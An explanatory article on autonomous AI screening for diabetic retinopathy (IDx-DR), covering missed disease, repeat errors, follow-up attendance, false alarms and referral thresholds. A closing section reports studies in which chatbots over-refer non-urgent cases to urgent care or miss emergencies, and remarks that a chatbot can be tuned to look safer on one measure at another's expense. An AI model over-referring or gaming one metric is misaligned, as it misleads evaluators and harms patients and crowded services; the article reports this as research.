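IDx-DR refers patients who test positive to a specialist and recommends that those who test negative be screened again in a year. Each is a safe default if it does the patient little harm even when the result is wrong. If the software misses a patient's disease, the harm depends on how quickly the disease progresses and whether the patient returns for screening. A patient who tests positive benefits only if a specialist sees them.

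### How serious the missed disease was

The software missed 25 of the 198 trial participants with more than mild retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues report that it flagged everyone at level 43 or higher on the ETDRS scale and 28 of the 29 people whose photographs showed significant macular swelling. So 24 of the 25 people it missed had level 35 disease without such swelling, which is the mildest disease that counts as "more than mild."

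The results were less reassuring for swelling that appeared on the OCT scans. The software flagged 16 of the 19 people with swelling at the center of the macula. Expert readers identified only six of the 19 from photographs, and the trial's counts imply that the three people the software missed were not among those six. This is therefore a weakness of screening by photograph in general.

The confidence intervals support Keane and Topol's objection that the trial had too few severe cases. The software's true detection rate could be as low as 82% for swelling visible in photographs and 60% for central swelling on scans.

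England's national screening program would probably not have referred most of the 24 people at level 35. In *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016*, Scanlon (2017) explains that the program considers this stage too early for referral and screens such patients again in a year, unless there are signs of damage near the center of the retina. American guidance recommends more frequent follow-up from level 35. A patient whom IDx-DR misses gets a negative result, so neither the patient nor the doctor learns from the test about the early retinopathy that the English program would have recorded.

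### Why a second test may repeat the mistake

The FDA argued that repeat screenings would give more chances to find missed disease. But its own evidence suggests that the software's mistakes are not random, which would make repeat screening less effective because the software may miss the same patient again the next year.

According to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, 12 of the 24 people in the side study of repeated tests had more than mild retinopathy. Across ten exams at least 15 minutes apart, the disease result changed for only one person. The summary does not report whether the consistent results were correct.

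Suppose instead that each test had an independent 87% chance of finding the disease. A person with the disease would have only about a one-in-four chance of testing positive ten times in a row, and about nine of the 12 would have received at least one negative result. The software was far more consistent. Its mistakes probably depend on lasting features of the eye, such as faint lesions or damage outside the photographed area, so a new photograph of an unchanged eye may well produce the same wrong answer.

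The effect on a screening program can be large. Let *s* be the software's sensitivity, *r* the share of missed patients who return a year later, and *q* the chance that the second test finds disease that the first one missed. The share of diseased patients whom the software still has not found after two tests is

(1 − *s*)(1 − *rq*).

If errors are independent, *q* equals *s*. If the software repeats its errors on unchanged eyes, *q* is only the share of missed patients whose disease becomes detectable during the year. The table starts with 1,000 people who have more than mild retinopathy. At a sensitivity of 87%, the first test misses 130 of them. The 20% in the second row is an illustrative assumption.

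| How the errors behave | Still missed if everyone returns | Still missed if half return |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 17 | 73 |
| Errors repeat unless the disease progresses, as it does in 20% | 104 | 117 |
| Errors repeat and no one's disease progresses | 130 | 130 |

The results in the last two rows are less serious than they look. If the software misses a patient twice because the disease has barely changed, the patient has lost little by waiting. The danger is that the disease will become detectable and then damage the patient's sight before the next test. Repeat screening can therefore protect patients even if the software repeats its mistakes, but only if the disease progresses slowly enough.

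Screening can miss a larger share of disease in the second round than in the first. In *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues (2020) compared a different algorithm with human graders, using photographs taken two years apart of 5,738 patients in Thailand. For each method, they simulated referral by removing the patients whose sight-threatening disease it had found in the first round. Sensitivity then fell from 95% to 90% for the algorithm and from 74% to 57% for the graders.

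The researchers think the second round was harder because it included the cases missed in the first and new disease that was still subtle. They did not report how many patients the algorithm missed twice. The graders worked without the earlier photographs, which they would often have in practice. Still, screening programs should not assume that a second test will be as sensitive as the first, whether software or people read the images.

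### How fast missed disease progresses

Much of the evidence for yearly or less frequent screening comes from people who have no retinopathy. *Screening Intervals for Diabetic Retinopathy and Implications for Care* describes a study in which only 0.3% of such patients developed sight-threatening disease within a year. It also describes 296 people in Iceland who had exams every two years until they developed retinopathy, and yearly after that. Over ten years, doctors found mild retinopathy in every patient who later developed macular edema or proliferative disease.

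These findings support a 12-month wait for patients whose negative results are correct. The 25 people whom IDx-DR missed already had retinopathy, so their risk was higher. In the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, cited by Scanlon, 6.2% of untreated eyes at about level 35 developed proliferative disease within a year. At that rate, one or two of the 24 people at level 35 would develop proliferative disease before their next screening.

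Limwattanayingyong and colleagues found a higher risk when they also counted macular edema. Among patients with moderate retinopathy and no edema at the first screening, 25% had sight-threatening disease two years later, compared with 8.6% of those with mild retinopathy and 1.7% of those with none. The moderate group included people whose disease was more advanced than level 35, so the risk for patients like the 24 was probably lower than 25%. But edema accounted for most of the sight-threatening disease in the study, and the argument for waiting applies least well to edema because it can develop at any stage.

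Retinopathy may also progress more slowly today than it did in the older study. *Prevalence and incidence of diabetic retinopathy (DR) in the UK population* reports on 404 people in Gloucestershire, England, who had newly reached levels 43 to 53. An estimated 4.5% developed proliferative disease within one year and 13.4% within three years. In the older study, the one-year risk was 11.3% at about level 43 and at least 44% at about level 53.

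American data support the same conclusion. *Progression of diabetic retinopathy in a longitudinal real-world study* (Lalwani, Wykoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 11.6% of eyes at ETDRS levels 43 to 53 worsened by two or more steps within two years. That may be an underestimate, because patients who moved to specialist care dropped out of the data.

IDx-DR flagged everyone in its trial whose disease had reached level 43. If it misses a patient's disease and the disease then advances to that level, the next screening therefore has a good chance of detecting it, and the disease will usually not yet be close to the proliferative stage.

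A screening program could screen higher-risk patients more often. *Use of personalised risk-based screening schedules to optimise workload and sojourn time* estimates that a person with type 2 diabetes has a 0.2% chance of needing referral within a year if their last screening found no retinopathy, and a 12.5% chance if it found moderate retinopathy. A randomized trial in England, *Safety and cost-effectiveness of individualised screening for diabetic retinopathy*, gave patients appointments at 6, 12 or 24 months according to their calculated risk. Shortening the interval based on retinopathy grade would not help patients whose disease IDx-DR misses, because the software recorded no disease. Other information, such as poor blood sugar control, could still identify some of them.

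### Whether patients return for the next screening

These estimates all assume that patients come back on time. Thykjær, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Attendance in a national screening program for diabetic retinopathy*, examined the records of 205,970 people in Denmark, where screening is tax-funded. Over six years, 53% of patients kept to their schedule. Another 35.5% were late at least once by more than a third of the planned interval, or over four months for a yearly exam. The remaining 11.5% came once and never returned, for no apparent reason.

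Patients with retinopathy, who most need the next screening, were more likely to be late for it than those without retinopathy. Any delay was associated with about twice the risk of progressing to severe or proliferative disease, and three or more delays with almost 13 times the risk. The delays may not have caused all of that difference, since people who miss eye exams may also have more trouble managing their diabetes.

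A practice that uses IDx-DR may have less support than a Danish clinic. The FDA requires warnings about follow-up care, but its special controls do not require a practice to keep a list of patients due for screening or to contact those who do not come.

### Whether referred patients see a specialist

The best-known evidence on referral after autonomous screening is the ACCESS trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. Researchers randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to two groups. One had an IDx-DR exam during a diabetes clinic visit. The other received a referral to an eye care provider and scripted advice about why the exam mattered.

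All 81 people in the AI group completed a diabetic eye exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group within six months. (The researchers excluded one person who had joined another eye study.) Many more people complete an exam when it does not require a second appointment.

The follow-up figures do not show that a positive result from software brings in more patients than a positive result from a human reader. The software reported disease in 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. The paper compares this with 22% in the other group, but that 22% consists of the same 18 people who went for a routine exam, none of whom had the disease. People in that group had only been told to get checked, whereas the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease.

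The number of sick patients was also small. Compared with a retina specialist's review of the photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that only ten of the 25 had the disease. The 16 who went to an eye care provider may not have included all ten. Teenagers whose parents arrange their appointments may also behave differently from the adults for whom the FDA authorized the software.

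*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 review, covers three studies of adults. In all three, AI assisted human graders, so none tested fully autonomous screening.

| Study | Attended after AI screening | Attended in comparison group | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 35.5% | 12.0% | 3 months |
| St. Louis | 55.4% | 18.7% | 3 to 12 months |
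| Rwanda | 51.5% | 39.6% | 1 month |

The Rwandan study is the most informative because it was randomized and everyone in it needed a referral. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the AI identified 275 of 827 patients for referral. The researchers told some of these patients immediately and the others later, after human grading. Attendance was about 12 percentage points higher among those told immediately, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. An immediate result probably helps, but by less than the other two studies suggest. Almost half of the patients who received one did not attend within the month.

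A fast report may not be enough if it reaches the doctor but not the patient. Bonilla-Escobar, Eibel and colleagues (2024), in *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh*, studied a program in which ophthalmologists read photographs taken mostly in primary care. The ophthalmologists finished about 80% of their reports on the day of the exam and sent them to the doctors who ordered the exams, but only 30.9% of exams with a recommendation to see a specialist led to a visit within six months. Patients with more severe retinopathy were more likely to go.

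In an Australian study, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, researchers tried to contact 28 people who had received referrals after AI screening. They reached 15, of whom nine (60%) had gone to their referral appointment. The most common reason for not going was forgetting the advice. If none of the 13 people they could not reach had gone, attendance would have been 32%.

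People who have never been screened may be the least likely to follow up. *Impact of Prior Diabetic Retinal Screening on Hospitalization and Ophthalmic Follow-Up* used medical codes to track patients with newly diagnosed proliferative retinopathy. Within 90 days, 62.5% of those with a known history of screening had a follow-up exam, compared with 26.8% of those without one. Medical codes may miss some screenings and visits. But the FDA wanted IDx-DR to reach people who were not getting eye exams, and their follow-up could be worse than an average follow-up rate suggests.

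Missed appointments can keep more patients from specialist care than the software's errors do. Among 1,000 people with more than mild retinopathy, software with 87% sensitivity would flag 870 and miss 130. If 64% of those flagged saw a specialist, as in ACCESS, 313 would not. At Pittsburgh's rate, about 600 would not. The software would miss more patients than skipped their referrals only if attendance rose above 85%. Those who skipped their referrals may also be sicker than those the software missed, since it flags nearly all severe cases.

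*Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* found that most economic models either assumed equal follow-up after AI and human screening or did not include follow-up. A randomized trial in US community health centers that compares autonomous screening with ordinary referral may provide better evidence. Its protocol is *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*.

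### When waiting is safe

Suppose a patient's disease becomes detectable the day after a negative test. The patient must wait for the next screening, may come late, and must then wait for a specialist. Let *T* be the interval between tests, *d* the patient's delay in returning, *w* the wait for a specialist, and *L* the time from when the software can reliably detect the disease until it causes lasting harm. The patient is safe if

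*T* + *d* + *w* < *L*.

A 12-month screening interval, a four-month delay and a six-month wait to see a specialist add up to 22 months. The Gloucestershire figures suggest that most people with retinopathy have that much time. Only about one in seven people at levels 43 to 53 progressed to proliferative disease within three years, and treatment can still prevent much of the vision loss at that stage. Some patients have less time, especially those who develop macular edema.

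For a stroke or sepsis, *L* may be only hours. A false negative that sent the patient home for a year could be fatal, and so could a correct positive that led to an appointment next week. Software for these conditions would need a different default, such as immediate review by a doctor. Repeating the test every hour could help with sepsis, but only if later tests did not repeat the first mistake. A fast-growing cancer might allow weeks or months, which is still too short for yearly screening.

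The same limit applies to other eye diseases, including the tumors and detachments that Keane and Topol warned about. The instruction "rescreen in 12 months" is safe for most people with early retinopathy but dangerous for a patient with a detached retina, who may need surgery within days.

Even for a slow disease, someone has to keep *d* and *w* short. England's program gets the names of people with diabetes from their family doctors and invites them each year. It sets targets for how many people receive an appointment on time and tracks those who have not attended for three years. In 2015–16, 82.8% of those invited attended. Scanlon reports that diabetic eye disease is no longer the leading cause of certifiable blindness among working-age people in England and gives the program part of the credit, although better diabetes care may also have contributed.

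A primary care practice could do much of this on a smaller scale. It could book a specialist appointment before a patient with a positive result leaves, call patients who miss it, and keep a list of return dates for patients with negative results.

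## When false alarms do little harm

After a false alarm, a specialist examines the patient and finds no retinopathy, and the patient has at least had an eye exam. The FDA saw no significant added risk in these referrals because doctors already recommend a yearly exam. But some patients have had one recently, and the specialist may order further tests. Unnecessary referrals also take appointments from patients who need them.

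### How many referrals are unnecessary

The share of positive results that are correct depends on the test's sensitivity *s*, its specificity *c*, and the share *k* of people who have the disease:

*s* × *k* / [*s* × *k* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *k*)].

The table applies the IDx-DR trial's sensitivity (87.4%) and specificity (89.5%) to 1,000 people, first at the trial's disease prevalence and then at a lower one.

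| Share with the disease | Correct referrals | False alarms | Missed cases | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24%, as in the trial | 211 | 79 | 31 | 73% |
| 10% | 87 | 94 | 13 | 48% |
| 5% | 44 | 99 | 6 | 31% |

The number of false alarms rises only slightly as the disease becomes rarer, because most people were already healthy. The predictive value falls mainly because there are fewer cases to find.

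A Danish study of different software had results close to those in the last row. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, analyzed 336 photographs from 183 patients at ten practices. About 6% of the photographs came from eyes with retinopathy of any degree, and 14 of the software's 45 positive results (31%) were correct. The eye clinic that re-examined these patients also noted other findings in 96 of them, including cataracts and possible signs of glaucoma. An unnecessary referral for retinopathy can therefore still lead to a useful finding.

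Lower specificity makes the problem worse. In *Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera*, another primary care study, 17 of 126 participants needed referral. The software flagged all 17 but also 46 others, so only 27% of its referrals were correct. With the accuracy measured in the IDx-DR trial, about 57% would have been correct.

A Swiss hospital used IDx-DR on a group of patients with very little disease. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) describes follow-up screening of patients in Lausanne whom specialists had already examined, found free of retinopathy and judged to be at low risk. The version used there grades the disease, and it rated 102 of 1,141 patients as having moderate or severe retinopathy. Specialists found disease that serious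 in only four of them, so the other 98 results were false alarms, even though specificity at this threshold was about 91%. The software missed no patients with disease that serious.

These patients are a direct test of the FDA's argument because they had already had a full exam. Under American guidance, some patients like these can wait two years for the next one, so a false alarm may lead to an exam before it is due.

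The exam may also lead to further tests. The software graded 285 of the Lausanne patients too high, including many it had called only mild. Of the 285, 266 had fluorescein angiography, in which clinicians inject dye into a vein and photograph it passing through the retina. Riotto and colleagues present the angiograms as confirmation of the specialists' grades, so a clinic outside a study might do fewer. Still, they are an example of the unnecessary procedures the FDA listed as a risk of false positives.

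### When to refer a doubtful case

A cautious test accepts some false alarms in order to miss fewer cases. How many it should accept depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of disease, a false alarm costs C_FP and a miss costs C_FN. Referring the patient costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, and not referring costs *p* × C_FN. Referral is the better choice when

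*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to study emergency advice from chatbots, but it applies equally to eye screening. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 5%. If a false alarm does 5 units of harm instead, the cutoff rises to 20%, and the test should no longer refer a patient with a 10% chance of disease.

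The next table shows the effect on a whole program, using the RetCAD software's accuracy before and after Poschkamp and colleagues lowered its threshold. It covers 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and again assigns each miss 20 units of harm.

| Setting | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost if a false alarm costs 1 | Total cost if a false alarm costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | 30 | 55 | 655 | 875 |
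| Lower threshold | 6 | 279 | 399 | 1,515 |

The lower threshold prevents 24 misses but causes 224 more false alarms, or about nine for each miss prevented. That is worthwhile when false alarms do little harm, but not when each does a quarter as much harm as a miss.

A threshold that suits one clinic may not suit another. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, the odds that a patient has it are a sixth of what they were in the IDx-DR trial. A borderline photograph that indicated a 20% chance of disease in the trial would indicate only about a 4% chance there, which is below the 5% cutoff. IDx-DR applies the same threshold everywhere, so it is in effect more cautious in healthier populations.

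The FDA did not publish a weight for either error, and the right ratio between the two weights varies from place to place. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of AI triage for Nigerian primary care, uses different weights for different conditions. It penalizes needless referrals lightly where hospitals have room and heavily where they are nearly full.

### Specialists' time

False alarms can harm patients other than those who receive them. Suppose an eye clinic can see 20 referred patients a week. In the example with 5% prevalence, screening 1,000 people produces 143 referrals, which would take the clinic about seven weeks. Without the 99 false alarms, it would need just over two. The false alarms make patients with retinopathy wait longer, a harm that the FDA does not discuss in its determination.

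Whether the software adds to specialists' work overall depends on how many people would have seen a specialist without it. If all 1,000 would have, the software avoids 857 visits. If none would have, it adds 143. It breaks even if about 14% would have gone anyway.

The best evidence of a saving comes from a clinic where every patient would otherwise have seen a specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested IDx-DR at a retina clinic in Bangladesh. The clinic had three specialists, took patients without appointments and had far more demand than it could meet. The trial randomly assigned 105 clinic days to use the AI's results (51 days) or not (54 days). Patients with diabetes who met the software's criteria had the AI exam on all 105 days. On AI days, patients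 with a negative result finished their visit without seeing a specialist, while on the other days every patient saw one.

| | AI days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial | 494 | 499 |
| Specialist hours | 763 | 819 |
| Diabetes visits with a specialist | 858 | 920 |
| Diabetes visits completed by AI alone | 331 | 0 |
| Completed diabetes visits per specialist hour | 1.59 | 1.14 |

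Productivity rose by 40%. Judging from the counts, the whole increase came from visits the AI completed alone, since the specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour on both kinds of day.

Specialists saw more patients who did not qualify for the AI exam, for instance because they had known retinopathy or poor vision. The rate rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 such patients per specialist hour. These are the patients who most need a retina specialist. However, the number of eye treatments scheduled per day did not rise, so the trial does not show that more patients were treated.

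The gain occurred despite a fairly high rate of false alarms. The software's specificity, measured against a human grader, was 84.0%, which implies that roughly four in ten positive results were wrong. In this clinic, those patients would have seen a specialist anyway, so the false alarms led to no extra specialist visits.

A primary care office whose patients rarely see a specialist should not expect the same result. Patients with negative results in the trial were also advised to have a general eye exam in three months, so some of the saved work may have moved elsewhere. The lead author was Abràmoff, whose company makes the software.

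A Spanish tool called NaIA-RD also seems to save work. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, it cut clinicians' workload more than fourfold when used autonomously. Family doctors had previously done the first reading, so the software again replaced existing work.

### Worry and lost trust

There is less evidence on how patients react to a false alarm about their eyes. *Levels of State and Trait Anxiety in Patients Referred to Ophthalmology* describes the psychological effects of eye referrals as previously unknown. It also cites two large studies in which 46% and 48% of optometrists' referrals for suspected glaucoma were false alarms, so needless referrals are common without AI too.

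Researchers have studied the question much more in cancer screening, with mixed results. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* cites a British review in which distress after a false-positive mammogram could last up to three years and was greater when follow-up tests were more invasive. A US study found only a brief rise in anxiety, perhaps because it used a general questionnaire instead of one designed for breast screening. *The half-painted picture*, a review of cancer screening and mental health, cites a lung cancer study of 2,812 people in which those with false positives were no more anxious than those with negative results after one or six months.

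A false alarm may also discourage people from returning for the next test. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes an analysis of more than 3.5 million US screenings. After a correct negative result, 77% of women returned for their next screening, compared with 67% after a false positive that led to a recommended biopsy, 61% after one that led to an early repeat scan, and 56% after two false positives in a row. Other data showed a relative drop of only about 3%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

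An eye exam probably causes less worry than a possible cancer diagnosis. But even a small drop in attendance at repeat screenings would matter, because they are the main protection for patients whose disease the software misses.

The same people may also get false alarms year after year. If the software's mistakes were independent from one year to the next, about two-thirds of healthy patients would have at least one false alarm in ten yearly tests. But IDx-DR gave very consistent results when it retested the same people, so its false alarms probably affect a smaller group of patients repeatedly. Those patients and their doctors would have good reason to stop believing the test. A clinic could skip the test for them and send them straight to an eye doctor each year.

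### When the next step can injure a healthy person

Mammography shows why the step after a positive result matters. *Should women under 50 be screened for breast cancer?* cites a US estimate that 49% of women would have at least one false positive in ten mammograms. If each mammogram carried the same, independent risk, that risk would be about 6.5%.

Suppose 1,000 women have a mammogram, five of them have cancer, and the test finds four. It also flags about 65 healthy women, so only 6% of the positive results are correct. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after a positive result. The table uses invented values for harm and assigns 50 to a missed cancer.

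| Next step | Cost to a healthy woman | Lowest probability of cancer that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| More images | 1 | 2% |
| Needle biopsy | 5 | 9% |
| Surgery | 50 | 50% |

A 6% chance of cancer justifies more images but not a biopsy. The images clear most of the healthy women and raise the probability of cancer for the rest, some of whom then need a biopsy. Doctors operate only after the biopsy has made cancer likely. If they operated on everyone with a positive mammogram, they would operate on 65 healthy women to treat four with cancer.

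IDx-DR's referral resembles the first step, which is why the software can be wrong in half of its referrals and still be useful.

Software that chose the treatment would need a much higher cutoff, so it would miss more disease at the same level of accuracy. A CT scan exposes a healthy person to radiation, and a clot-dissolving drug can cause dangerous bleeding in someone who is not having a stroke. In an emergency, there may also be little time for a safer test first.

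### Chatbots that send people to the emergency room

A general chatbot can only give advice, but the advice may be to go to an emergency department. Needless visits can be expensive and can add to crowding that delays care for others. The FDA has proposed to count such visits against generative devices.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 patient cases and varied details such as race, sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms. The service advised patients to wait a day or two in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to cases that patients could manage at home, usually a routine appointment and never an emergency department.

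Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% figure comes from only four descriptions of two conditions, asthma and a diabetic emergency. They gave the same four cases to six other models. In the original format, which required choosing one of four letters, the models missed 17% of the emergencies. When they answered rewritten versions in their own words, they missed 50%. All of those misses were advice to see a doctor soon, often the same day, and many answers told the patient when to go to an emergency department instead. The original test therefore found a real weakness, but 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies.

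Yamin and colleagues asked whether the problem was poor medical judgment or a badly chosen cutoff. They had several models estimate the probability that each case was an emergency, then separately asked them for advice. All the models ranked the cases well. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and wrongly sent 12% to 28% of the other cases to an emergency department. ChatGPT Health had wrongly sent about 10% but had caught far fewer emergencies.

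The researchers then told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They could not test ChatGPT Health, whose instructions are not public, but much of its failure may have come from an unstated cutoff that nobody had deliberately chosen.

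Two other tests measured both kinds of error. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models patient messages that revealed information in stages. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases. Their figures are not directly comparable because each test defines an emergency differently.

| Test | System | Urgent cases missed | Needless urgent referrals |
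|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 52% | About 10% of non-emergencies |
| Hua and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% of non-urgent cases |
| Hua and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% of non-urgent cases |
| Hua and colleagues | HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9% | 0.5% of non-urgent cases |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | 5.5% | 47.6% of cases that could wait a day or two |

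In the psychiatric test, chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. A developer can therefore make a chatbot look safer on one measure by making it worse on the other, so testers need to report both.

As in eye screening, false alarms outnumber real cases when the condition is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 health conversations are urgent, and a chatbot has GPT-5.5's error rates. It would catch 90 of the 100 urgent cases but also send about 1,630 people to urgent care needlessly, or about 18 for every urgent case it caught.

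Chatbots can ask another question, which, like taking extra images after a mammogram, puts little burden on the patient. In the *CARE-Bench* cases where the patient had not yet given enough information, the models asked one only 33.5% of the time, even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. More often, they recommended a non-urgent medical visit.
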